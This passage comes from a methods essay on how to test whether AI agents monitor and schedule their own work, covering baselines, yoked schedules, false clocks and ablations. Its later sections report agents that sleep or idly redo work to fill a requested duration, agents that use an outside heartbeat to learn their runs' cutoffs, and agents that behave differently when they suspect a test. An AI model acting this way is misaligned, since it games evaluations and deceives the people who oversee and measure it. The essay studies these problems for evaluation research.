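The hour-of-day table's score depends on when the builds run. If all the short builds run by day and all the long ones by night, the table scores 1.0 without using any information about the build itself. In that case, an agent that seems to base its schedule on the task may be using only the time of day.

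The if-then rule is usually the hardest to beat and also the hardest to choose, because there are so many possible rules. It is sensible to give the task logs to someone who doubts the agent's self-regulation and let them write the best rule they can, using anything except the agent's own state. If the agent still outperforms that rule, the skeptic may have missed a pattern in the task, but fewer explanations remain.

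The ideal scheduler sets the upper limit on performance. Here the if-then rule already reaches that limit, so even an agent with perfect knowledge of its own state couldn't do better. Performance can reveal self-monitoring only on tasks where the best rule falls well short of the ideal.

### Equal budgets of calls and tokens

An agent can also win by using more model calls or tokens, so each schedule should get the same number of both. In the build example, the penalty for each check accounts for the calls. If people can't agree on a penalty, the experimenter can set a cap. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allowed each model a fixed number of planning rounds per task and counted unfinished tasks as failures. If one schedule succeeds more often under the cap and uses fewer rounds, the experimenter can rank it higher without setting a penalty.

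Matching the number of model calls between the agent and a fixed schedule isn't enough, because the number of tokens per call can differ widely. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers resources and makes tools. The model chose an action at every step whether or not it planned, but it wrote about 560 tokens per game when it never planned and 38,836 when it planned at every step. It scored 0.349 when it planned at every step, barely above the 0.343 it scored when it never planned.

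Choosing a delay also uses tokens. If reading and thinking about the build log adds 0.6 per build, the total for the agent that reads the build type rises to 1.6, and it does worse than the timetable. A fixed schedule doesn't use tokens to choose its times, so under a token cap it should be free to use the tokens it saves on the work itself.

### When another look is worth its cost

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of when thinking is worth its cost, known as the value of computation. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain it with an agent that has a default action $\alpha$ and can either take it now or think first. Let $\alpha_S$ be the action the agent would take after a computation $S$, $U$ the value of an action's outcome, and $TC(|S|)$ the cost of the time that $S$ takes. The net value of the computation is

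$$V(S) = U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha) - TC(|S|).$$

The outcome of $S$ is unavailable beforehand, so the agent uses expected values. It keeps choosing the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has a positive one, and then it acts.

Following this rule exactly is rarely possible, because a computation may be useful only because of others it leads to. Russell and Wefald's approximation evaluates each computation as if it were the last. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general, but its program for the board game Othello still soundly beat a standard search that used the same evaluation function, and it examined far fewer positions. *Learning to select computations* (2017) includes the benefit of continuing optimally afterwards in the value of a computation. *Rational Metareasoning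 for Large Language Models* (2024) turns the same trade-off into a training reward for language models.

The early check in the build example works in much the same way, although it looks at the world instead of thinking. Let $p$ be the chance that the build is long. Checking at 4 minutes and again at 40 costs $1 + p$ on average. Checking only at 40 costs $1 + 18(1-p)$, because a short build then sits finished for 36 minutes. The value of the early check is the difference:

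$$V = 18(1-p) - p = 18 - 19p.$$

This is positive unless $p$ is above about 95%. Suppose an hour-of-day table shows that 90% of night builds are long and 90% of day builds are short. The best schedule is still to check at 4 minutes, day and night, and the cost stays at 1.5. The table helps predict build length, but not well enough to change the decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows mathematically that, under one particular measure of loss, choosing computations by how much they reduce uncertainty is the same as choosing them by their immediate effect on the decision, but that this is not true in general.

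The agent's own state matters when it makes decisions about its own work. For example, the agent can reread its repair before starting a build. Rereading uses 1 unit and catches half of all errors, and each missed error wastes 20 units. If $e$ is the chance that the repair is wrong, rereading saves an average of $0.5 \times 20e - 1 = 10e - 1$ units, so it is worthwhile when $e$ is above 10%. A good schedule for rereading therefore depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong. But that estimate could come from the agent or from a table of past error rates for each type of file, which might predict $e$ just as well.

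### Gains without monitoring, and monitoring without gains

An agent can beat fixed schedules without monitoring itself, even if its designers built it to reason about its own reasoning. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge used Russell and Wefald's rule to decide when an agent should rethink its plans. The agent moves around a grid called Tileworld, trying to reach holes that appear and disappear. It outperformed both "bold" agents, which finish each plan before reconsidering, and "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity.

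The agent estimated whether rethinking was worthwhile from statistics about how Tileworld changes, which Schut and Wooldridge assumed it already knew. They wrote that the best time to reconsider "depends only on events that happen in the environment". The agent therefore outperformed the fixed policies by tracking the world, and it didn't need any sign that its own reasoning had gone wrong.

The opposite also happens. In a modified version of the build example, half the repairs are faulty, and the build stops after 4 minutes if the repair is faulty but runs for 40 if it is sound. Build length now depends on whether the agent was right. The agent judges its own repair, and each judgment, faulty or sound, is right 90% of the time. When it thinks the repair is faulty, it checks at 4 minutes and, if the build is still running, again at 40, for an average penalty of 1.1. When it thinks the repair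 is sound, it skips the early check, and the average penalty is 2.8 because one time in ten the build stops after 4 minutes and the agent doesn't find out until 40.

The agent's average penalty is 1.95, compared with 1.5 for the timetable, even though the agent monitors itself accurately and acts on the result. If it also understood the penalties, it would keep the early check regardless of its confidence, and its wake times would be identical to the timetable's. A performance gain is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for metacognition. The comparison measures the value of the agent's timing and can rule out simpler explanations for that value.

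### Systems that learn when to look again

Researchers have trained several language-model systems to decide when to plan, reflect or observe, but few have compared them with good fixed schedules. Li and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. Their system, PACE, plans up to eight actions and chooses how many to carry out before it observes and plans again, which is close to choosing how long to sleep. In one example from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a version that always carried out four actions pushed a box into a corner, where the box stayed stuck. PACE observed again right after the risky push and solved the puzzle.

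Li and colleagues tested every fixed number of actions from one to eight and chose the best after seeing the results, which favours the fixed schedule. PACE still succeeded more often in all seven settings, by 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points, and used fewer planning rounds. It also beat random choices and a rule that repeated the previous choice. The random choices were uniform, though, and drawing them in the same proportions as PACE's own choices would have been a closer match. Li and colleagues also don't describe a baseline with a tuned timetable of unequal steps, such as single actions early in a puzzle and longer runs later. In the build example, such a timetable accounted for most of the agent's gain.

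All these versions used the same trained weights. This avoids differences between models, but it may favor PACE, because the model learned its actions while choosing its own timing. Training a separate model for each fixed number of actions would show how much this matters.

PACE also beat rules that set the timing from the model's uncertainty about its next actions. PACE sets the timing from the history of observations and actions, without a counter for its remaining budget. So on these tasks, the schedules tied most explicitly to the model's own state were not the best.

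Three other systems learn when to think. Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide at each step of Crafter whether to write a new plan. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SR²AM, which decides at each turn whether to plan, and tests it on mathematics, science, financial tables and web research. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents KnowSelf, which decides before each action whether to act directly, reflect, or look up written advice. The table gives KnowSelf's results with Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

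| System | Learned timing | Always | Never | Fixed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paglieri and colleagues (game score) | 0.387 | 0.349 (untrained 70B model) | 0.298 | 0.379 (untrained 70B model, every 4 steps) |
| SR²AM, Deng and colleagues | 66.6% | 65.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| KnowSelf, Qiao and colleagues | 84.3% | 77.6% | 78.4% | Not reported |

In Crafter, the agent with learned timing and the agent with a fixed schedule differ in training as well as timing. The agent with learned timing is a small model that went through two stages of training, while the agent that plans every four steps is a large model without that training. The small model that never plans had comparable training, so the gap between 0.298 and 0.387 is decent evidence that planning helps, but it doesn't show that the timing of the plans helps. Testing that would require training the small model to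 plan at the best fixed interval.

These agents also seem prone to fixed patterns. When Paglieri and colleagues prompted models to plan only when necessary, the models often planned either at every step or not at all. The small model first learned from example games in which a teacher planned at a constant interval of between 2 and 12 steps in each game. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) then adjusted the timing, but under one training setting the agent ended up planning only once, at the start of the game. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised planning, the agents planned less and scored about the same.

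Paglieri and colleagues also had another language model judge the new plans. It classed 41% as justified replacements, for example because a monster had appeared or the player's food was low. Both reasons are facts about the game rather than the model, since the food level is the character's.

SR²AM's learned timing used about 10% fewer tokens than planning at every turn and was 1.4 percentage points more accurate. The agent skipped planning on only about 15% of turns, so the two versions behaved similarly. SR²AM also first learned when to plan by imitation. Deng and colleagues had a language model mark where planning was needed in another model's reasoning, then trained SR²AM on those marks. Reinforcement learning later rewarded SR²AM for its own correct answers, which could tie its decisions to its own abilities. Deng and colleagues suggest checking those decisions against what turned out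 to be needed, but they haven't done so.

KnowSelf is more plausibly about the agent itself, because its training labels come from the agent's own attempts. The label is to act directly if the agent's first attempt was right, to reflect if only the second was right, and to look up advice if both were wrong. But the agent made those attempts before training, so the labels describe the abilities of a weaker version. The trained model may have learned which situations are generally hard, and an observer with the same transcript could learn that too.

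KnowSelf looked up advice for only 15% of its actions. The methods in the "always" and "never" columns differ from it in training as well as timing, so they aren't clean comparisons. Qiao and colleagues also forced KnowSelf to use advice at every step, and it did worse, which suggests that too much advice hurts. A useful further test would give the agent advice on every seventh action, or on a random 15% of actions. If either version scored about the same as KnowSelf, the benefit would come from the amount of advice rather than from choosing when to use it.

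### Yoked schedules

A yoked schedule replays one run's wake times in another run. The method comes from research on animal learning, in which an experimenter pairs two rats at random. One gets food whenever it presses a lever, and the other gets the same food at the same moments whatever it does. Any difference in their behaviour therefore seems to come from the first rat's control over the food.

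In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that random differences between animals can produce a systematic difference between the group that controls the food and the yoked group. Suppose half the rats in each group are excitable and half are calm, and none of them learns what the lever does. Excitable rats bump into it more often and earn 10 pellets, while calm rats earn 2. Each pellet makes an excitable rat one unit more active and has no effect on a calm one. In the group that controls the food, activity rises by 10 for excitable rats and 0 for calm ones, an average of 5. In the yoked group, an excitable rat is equally likely to receive 10 pellets or 2, so its activity rises by 6 on average, and the group average is 3. The groups differ by 2 although no rat has learned anything.

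The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose we take the wake times from the agent that reads the build type and replay them on a randomly chosen build. If the replayed schedule runs out before the build ends, the harness checks once more at 40 minutes. Half the time the two builds are the same type, and the penalty is 1. The penalty is 2 for a short schedule on a long build and 19 for a long schedule on a short build. The average is 5.75, compared with 1.0 for the original run. The agent achieved the lower penalty without consulting its own state, yet the difference could easily be mistaken for strong evidence of self-regulation.

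Using the same build in both runs removes this difference, and the yoked cost falls to 1.0. Church's problem can still arise in other ways. The agent may find the bug at once in one run and spend an hour on a wrong theory in the other, and each run's wake times will suit its own progress. Swapping the roles of the two runs doesn't help, because each schedule still fits the run that produced it.

Agents have an advantage over rats here, since an experimenter can copy them. A better design replaces one wait at a time:

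1. Save the whole run just before the agent chooses a wait, including its context, its memory files and the state of the build.
2. Start two groups of copies from that point. In one group, use the wait the agent chose.
3. In the other group, use a wait from a different run that had reached the same point in the same build, but with a different level of confidence or remaining budget.
4. Compare the results, and repeat this from many saved points.

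The copies start out identical, so differences between individuals can't create a gap at the start. The borrowed wait must therefore come from a run in a different state. A wait from an identical copy would fit as well as the agent's own, and the test would find no difference even if the agent regulated itself perfectly.

Copies of the agent diverge once they start running because sampling differs, so each group needs several copies and the comparison should cover a short period. The agent may also notice that it asked for 40 minutes and woke after 10. The experimenter can prevent this by removing the original request from both groups' contexts and showing both the same neutral message about the timer. The experimenter should also run the same procedure on a scheduler that follows a plain if-then rule. If that scheduler also seems to benefit from its own waits, the design has a flaw.

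### Counting runs and tuning fairly

If an agent wakes 50 times in each of ten runs, the experimenter has ten independent results and not 500. Wake-ups in one run share a task, a context and any early mistake. When each run contains $m$ wake-ups and two wake-ups from the same run have correlation $\rho$, a total of $N$ wake-ups carries about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

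independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 500 wake-ups are worth about 46. It is simpler to give each run one schedule, compute one score per run and compare the scores. Runs of the same task are also alike, so a claim about new tasks needs many tasks and not just many runs.

Deng and colleagues compared planning at every turn with selective planning on 330 questions, with three attempts at each. If all 990 attempts were independent, a score near 66% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, slightly more than the difference between the two versions. Attempts at the same question aren't independent, so the real uncertainty in each score could be larger. But comparing the two versions question by question, on the same questions, could give a more precise estimate of the difference. The token saving needs the same kind of comparison before anyone can say how reliable it is.

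The experimenter should choose the interval, the timetable and the if-then rule on one set of tasks, freeze them, and run the comparison on another. Otherwise, with enough candidate timetables and only a few builds, one timetable will fit those builds by luck. The agent's prompt should be chosen and frozen in the same way, because a developer who keeps rewording it until the agent wins has tuned the agent on the test. Li and colleagues chose the best fixed schedule, and the threshold for their uncertainty rules, on the test tasks themselves. This helped PACE's competitors, so it doesn't undermine PACE's win, but a loss would have been hard to interpret.

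Each comparison should include a confidence interval for the difference, computed over tasks. In the build example, the agent that reads the build type does as well as the timetable on short builds and saves 1 on long ones. The 95% interval for the average saving is about 0.28 to 0.72 with 20 builds, split evenly between short and long, and narrows to 0.40 to 0.60 with 100.

KnowSelf's success rate on ALFWorld corresponds to 113 of 134 tasks, compared with 105 for the best Llama-3.1-8B system that never used advice. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −3 to +15 percentage points. Comparing the two systems task by task would probably narrow it.

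## Changing time and workload to see whether the schedule follows

Comparing an agent with fixed schedules measures how useful its timing is. To find out what the timing depends on, an experimenter can change one thing outside the agent, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the schedule changes. In the build example, the progress bar stood at 10% after 4 minutes, so about 36 minutes remained, and the agent waited 40. The experimenter could start many copies from that point and show half of them a bar at 40%, which leaves 6 minutes. If those copies wait about 7 minutes, the bar affects the wait, but if they still wait 40, it has no effect.

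The size of the response matters too. If $x$ is the variable that changed, here the time remaining, and $D$ is the wait, then

$$b = \frac{\log(D_2/D_1)}{\log(x_2/x_1)}$$

is 1 when the wait changes in proportion to $x$ and 0 when it doesn't change at all. A drop from 40 minutes to 7 gives $b \approx 0.97$, and a drop from 40 to 20 gives 0.39.

### Five changes worth making

| Change | Timer or fixed instruction | Trained habit | Agent that responds to the task |
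|---|---|---|---|
| Every clock the agent can read moves forward three hours | Same waits | The new hour may bring on a different wait, such as a lunch break | Same waits, unless the hour affects the build |
| The deadline moves from 3 hours away to 30 minutes | Same waits | Perhaps shorter waits, but much the same for any deadline | Shorter waits if the old ones would miss the deadline |
| The budget falls from ten checks to two | Same waits until the checks run out | Perhaps some general thrift | Saves its checks for when the build is likely to end |
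| The build will end after 10 minutes instead of 40, and the bar shows it | Same waits | The usual wait for a build | Wakes soon after 10 minutes |
| The build has already ended at the first check | Keeps waking | May go on checking | Stops |

A habit is the hardest explanation to rule out because it can depend on a cue. A model trained on thousands of build logs may shorten its waits whenever a log looks nearly complete. The experimenter can make the cue conflict with the real state of the task, for example by setting the clock to noon when the build is two minutes from finishing. An agent that relies on the clock will still take a midday break.

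Each variable also needs at least three levels. With only two, an agent that reacts to the word "deadline" looks the same as one that works out how much time is left. Someone should read the harness and the prompts beforehand, because an agent following a written rule that ties the wait to the progress bar would pass every test in the table.

### Where an agent gets the time

A language model has no internal clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) lists the information about time that a model has while it writes. Training gives it information about how long tasks take people, and the harness may supply the current time. It has no information about its own speed or how many seconds have passed since it began its answer. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another.

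An agent has more evidence of elapsed time, because its tools leave traces. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found time information in every transcript they examined, including tool-call durations, file dates and timestamps in build logs. They asked three agents, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, how long their finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. When they removed the time cues from the transcripts, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two agents' errors reached about 2.6. The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' encrypted reasoning, so the missing cues may not explain the whole increase. The effect was also much smaller when a set of short science questions was excluded, with errors of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

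An agent can estimate elapsed time fairly well without any special access to itself. In an earlier study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of visible events in a Claude Code transcript, which anyone with the transcript could count, correlated with runtime at 0.91. The agents' own estimates correlated with runtime at 0.86.

Because of these traces, the experimenter has to change all the clocks together in a false-clock test. If the harness's timestamps move forward three hours but the file dates don't, the agent may believe either one, or notice that something is wrong. Shifting every timestamp by the same amount changes the hour but not the time elapsed, so it tests for daily habits. It helps to run a separate test that stretches the gaps between timestamps, to see whether the agent uses elapsed time.

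In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) ran a clean version of the elapsed-time test on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it to choose between actions such as reusing a stored result, refreshing it, or waiting for a job to end. They described the task in the prompt, including details such as how long the stored result stays valid, but fed the elapsed time directly into the model's internal activity as a number. The model chose correctly in 93% of cases with the true time, 55% with the time set to zero, and 33% with the time from another example.

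A false clock did more harm than no clock because the model acted on it. When the false time called for a different action from the true time, and that action was available, the model chose it about nine times in ten. Random errors wouldn't produce this pattern, so the clock was affecting the choice.

Siavoshian and colleagues do not claim that the model keeps track of time by itself, since it was given the time and learned how to use it from 12,000 labelled examples. Before this training, it scored 37% with or without a timestamp in the prompt, which shows that an agent can be given the time and not use it.

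### Judging when to look again

Deciding whether old information is still current is similar to deciding when to check a build. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test of the first decision with 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios that range from live stock prices to published regulations. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Every conversation comes in three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last message. The gap is around 3 seconds, 3 minutes or 3 hours in fast-changing scenarios, and around 3 minutes, 3 days or 3 months in slow ones.

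People judged which versions called for a fresh look, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 on which the judgements were clear. They scored each model by

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{call, when needed}} + p_{\text{no call, when not needed}}\right),$$

so that guessing earns 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With them, none scored above 65%.

The timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a fresh look. Suppose a model's calls rise from 30% to 50% in both cases. Its score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.7) = 50\%$ before and $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5) = 50\%$ after. The clock has affected the agent, but the agent isn't following the time on the clock. An experimenter who compared only "clock" with "no clock" would have missed this distinction.

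The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, both among conversations with gaps of around 3 minutes and among those with gaps of around 3 days. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is. That would be a fixed response to conversation length, and it would fail whenever a long conversation happens quickly.

These models are old by now (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were among the best). The weakness also looks fixable, because targeted training on part of the dataset greatly improved five small models on scenarios they hadn't seen.

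### Asking agents to work for a set time

AgentTime tests whether an agent works for as long as it is asked to. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering science questions, software, office work and automated research. Each agent did each task three times from a fresh start, with a different requested duration each time. The three durations usually differed by a factor of four, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. Each prompt ended with an instruction to work for the full period. The agent could check the time and stop at any point, and nobody prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

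| | Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | GPT-6 Astra (Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical deviation | 2.86 times | 1.77 times | 1.18 times |
| Slope, all tasks pooled | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Slope within a task | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Increase in runtime when the request is 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The deviation is the factor by which a run's length typically differed from the requested time, in either direction. For a one-hour request, a deviation of 2.86 means stopping after about 21 minutes or nearly three hours, while Astra's 1.18 means stopping after about 51 or 71 minutes.

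The slope is the $b$ from the build example, fitted over many runs. With $R$ for the request and $T$ for the runtime,

$$\log T = a + b \log R.$$

The pooled slopes are misleading because the longer requests went with harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Suppose an agent ignores every request and always spends 5 minutes on an easy task and 80 on a hard one. The experimenter asks for 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes on the easy task, and for 20, 80 and 320 on the hard one. A line through all six runs has a slope of 0.6, but the slope within each task is 0. Fable's pooled slope of 0.59 is therefore very weak evidence that it follows requests, and its within-task slope of 0.24 is the better measure.

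Fable's runtimes differed widely between tasks, which is evidence against a fixed timetable despite its slope of 0.24. Its within-task slope was 0.77 on five benchmarks of open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, and 0.16 on the other 13. On one optimisation problem, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the requests were 10, 40 and 150 minutes. It seems to work until it sees nothing more to do, so its runtime depends on the task. However, runtimes could differ between tasks even if the agent makes no decisions about time, because harder tasks take more steps.

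Fable also tended to think first and check the clock later. On one chemistry question with a requested time of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It said the check was to pace itself within the requested time, and it answered at 15 minutes. This run was in Codex, where Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had moved Fable to see whether the harness explained its timing.

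For that comparison, they ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Fable's within-task slope rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and Astra's fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Changing the harness therefore shifted the slope by about 0.15, and changing the model shifted it by about 0.7. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, but repeating some of Fable's Claude Code runs through that provider moved its slope by only 0.06.

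An earlier post from the same project, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, emphasized the harness more, reporting that GPT models take 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. Both findings can be right. On the same task with the same request, Fable typically ran 1.7 times longer in Codex than in Claude Code, so a harness can lengthen all of an agent's runs without making them follow the request much better.

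Each agent ran each task only once per duration, with one wording of the request, so results for single tasks are noisy. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. The slopes differ so much between the three tested models that their figures are a poor guide to the newer models.

### Being on time without working

Astra's good timekeeping looks less impressive in the transcripts. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, the agent appeared to finish, then ran a command to sleep. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Among the 49 on-time runs on tasks other than plain questions, there were only 11 in which the agent was still changing its result or running a job it needed in the last fifth of the time.

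The scores are consistent with this. Astra ran about 12 times longer on a task's longest request than on its shortest, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. Extra time sometimes helped. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when the request was 15 minutes and 100% when it was an hour.

An agent that sleeps for the last 40 minutes of an hour has matched the duration without managing its work. It would look the same in a log of start and end times as an agent that planned and carried out an hour of work. A test of self-regulation should therefore record what the agent does near the end of the period as well as when it stops.

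### Predicting one's own runtime

An agent that plans its own work needs some idea of how long each step will take. Garikaparthi tested how well GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models could estimate this on 68 tasks. Each model first estimated how many seconds it would need, then did the task. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The open models guessed too low, and their guesses had no significant correlation with the actual times. In six longer tasks with tools, the estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

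Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer, and included 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. GPT-5 picked correctly in 2 of the 11. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, which suggests that GPT-5 was judging by apparent difficulty. The other three models scored between 45% and 55% on the same pairs, so the result comes from only one of four models on a small set. The design is still good for testing schedulers, because apparent difficulty and actual duration point to different answers.

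The newer agents in AgentTime made better forecasts, but they were still inaccurate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to forecast how long it would take on all 222 tasks, then compared the forecasts with separate runs that had no requested duration. Fable's forecasts missed by a typical factor of 2.6, Astra's by 2.9 and Sol's by 3.8, and most were too high. Astra can fill a given hour to within a few minutes, but it is much less accurate at predicting how long a task will take it. Forecasting requires some knowledge of one's own way of working, while filling an hour only requires a clock, and the model that followed requests best was no better than the others at forecasting.

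### Budgets

An agent that adjusts its schedule to its remaining budget is monitoring itself, if only in the weak sense of reading a counter.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the monitoring half in *BAGEN*. They had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, solve box-pushing puzzles, answer search questions, repair software and run a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run without enforcing a budget, then replayed it turn by turn and asked the same model either to give a range for how much more budget it would need or to say that it could no longer finish within the budget.

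In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that later failed, they still called success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. A harness that stopped each run at the first "impossible" would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In that case, the control would have come from the harness rather than the model.

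For the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple projection. If an agent has spent $C_k$ after $k$ of $T$ turns, the projection for the rest is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{C_k}{k}\,T - C_k,$$

so an agent that has spent $300 after 3 of 12 turns should need another $900. The models usually beat this projection for warehouse space, especially early on, but often didn't for money. Where the projection does as well, a good estimate is no sign that the agent knows anything about itself.

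The models in BAGEN only answered questions about old runs, so their estimates couldn't change what happened. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour by giving seven models a web search tool or a calculator and limiting its use. The models reacted unevenly to information about cost, sometimes in ways that made their results worse. They often exceeded budgets stated in the prompt and failed to track implicit ones. Even without a limit, GPT-5.5 gained little from choosing when to search. On one set of questions, it scored 0.85 whether it made that choice or never searched, while perfect choices would have scored 0.94.

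### Obedience

In most of these experiments, the agent is told what to do about time. AgentTime's prompt includes an instruction to work for the full period, so Astra's slope of 0.90 measures how well it follows a written instruction, which is one of the five explanations. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that this ability comes from training that rewards models for following requested durations.

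The training setup in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) goes further. After each step, the harness shows the agent how many tokens it has left. The prompt instructs the agent to decide how many tokens to use in the next step, write that number in its first line and keep to it. An agent that complies will adapt closely to any budget, which is useful, but the decision to regulate token use comes from the prompt rather than the agent.

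One way to separate obedience from self-direction is to give agents the same deadline in three forms. The first group gets an order to finish by 18:00. The second reads in the prompt that the build server shuts down at 18:00. The third can find the shutdown time only in a log that the agents have reason to open. If the waits change only in the first group, the agents are following orders. If the waits also change in the third group, the agents have worked out for themselves that the shutdown matters.

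Some existing tasks leave the timing open in this way. In *Words to World* (2026), agents chose how many hours of a patient's health data to observe before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol used 6.4 hours in the Codex harness and got 56.7% of the answers exactly right. In the Factory harness, it used 11.9 hours and got 60.0%. Since the observation time nearly doubled with the change of harness, it isn't purely the model's own choice. To test whether the choice follows the task, one would move the informative part of the record earlier or later and see whether the observation time changes with it.

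### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Few users would ask for a full 20 minutes of work on a multiple-choice question, so an agent given this request could reasonably infer that someone is measuring its timing. A false clock is even riskier, because one overlooked file date can reveal it.

Agents may also look into the timing of their runs without being asked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation in which Von Arx and colleagues report that agents, apparently from internal runs at OpenAI, used an outside "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. An agent that discovers the experimenter's cutoff can schedule its work around it instead of around the task. In AgentTime, the timer and the grader ran outside the agent's container, and the agent didn't know the cutoff.

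If only the copies of the agent with the false clock suspect a test, a difference between the groups could come from the suspicion rather than the clock. If every copy is equally suspicious, the difference still comes from the change, though the agent might act differently in ordinary work. The experimenter can reduce the risk of uneven suspicion by keeping the changes small and plausible, and by giving the comparison group a clock that runs through the same altered software but shows the true time. Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested will catch some cases, but an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

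### How far a moving schedule gets

Suppose the copies that saw the bar at 40% wait about 7 minutes, and the waits also follow the bar at several other levels, even when the time of day and the appearance of the log suggest a different wait. If neither the prompt nor the harness contains a rule for this, then a timer, an instruction and a simple habit are all poor explanations, and the agent is responding to the task.

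An agent that never consults its own state can still pass all of these tests if the experimenter changes only the clock and the task. It can calculate a 7-minute wait from a progress bar at 40%, and it would get the same answer whether it was sure of its repair or seriously doubted it. A shorter deadline might also make an agent less confident, and that might shorten the wait, but the waits alone can't show whether this happened or the agent responded directly to the deadline.

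## Removing or scrambling the agent's self-monitoring

An ablation removes or disables one part of a system to see what that part contributed. If an agent decides how long to wait from a progress bar alone, disabling its self-monitoring should not change its schedule. Many ablations only switch the part off, which is the weakest version of the test.

Suppose the build-watching agent writes a short note about its errors and confidence before it chooses each delay. Switching off the note removes the information in it, but also a hundred or so tokens of text and the computation that produced them, which may have included reasoning about the build log. If the self-monitor is a separate part of a neural network, switching it off also removes parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and leaves a smaller network. Any of these losses could change how long the agent waits.

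### From switching off to swapping

An experimenter can separate these explanations by replacing the monitor's output instead of removing it.

| What happens to the monitor | What stays the same | What a change in the schedule shows |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter removes it | Nothing | The monitor did something, perhaps only by adding text or computation |
| Its average replaces its output | Format, length and typical level | Variation in the output matters |
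| Its outputs change places within the run | The mix of values as well | Each value has to come at the right moment |
| Another run's outputs replace them | The usual course of values over a run | The values have to come from this run |
| Irrelevant content of equal length, or an unrelated module of equal size, replaces it | The amount of text or the number of parameters | Relevant content matters, beyond length or size |

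Replacements other than averaging test whether the content of self-monitoring matters. Averaging tests only whether the output needs to vary, and removal doesn't test the content at all. Written notes can't be averaged, so the experimenter would use one middling note throughout, such as "fairly confident, one error so far".

As with logged readings, shuffling also removes any drift during a run. Suppose a monitor reports low confidence in the first half of every run and high confidence in the second, whatever happens. Its outputs depend only on elapsed time, but shuffling them changes the agent's waits, which makes it look as if the waits depend on real self-monitoring. Substituting another run's outputs leaves the waits unchanged, because every run has the same sequence. The other run should be on the same task, since notes from a different task would change the agent's information about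 its work as well as about itself.

If an agent relies on a signal, a wrong value can do more harm than a missing one, as Siavoshian and colleagues found with elapsed time.

### Xie's three modules

Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, built three self-monitoring modules and tested whether they helped agents. The agents were small networks of about 37,400 parameters, not language models, and they learned by trial and reward to survive in a simulated world.

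The metacognition module produced a confidence score, a measure of surprise at the agent's own internal state, and attention weights for the fast, medium and slow parts of the network. The temporal self-model predicted the agent's internal state five steps ahead. The subjective duration module produced "felt time", which adjusted how much the agent valued later rewards.

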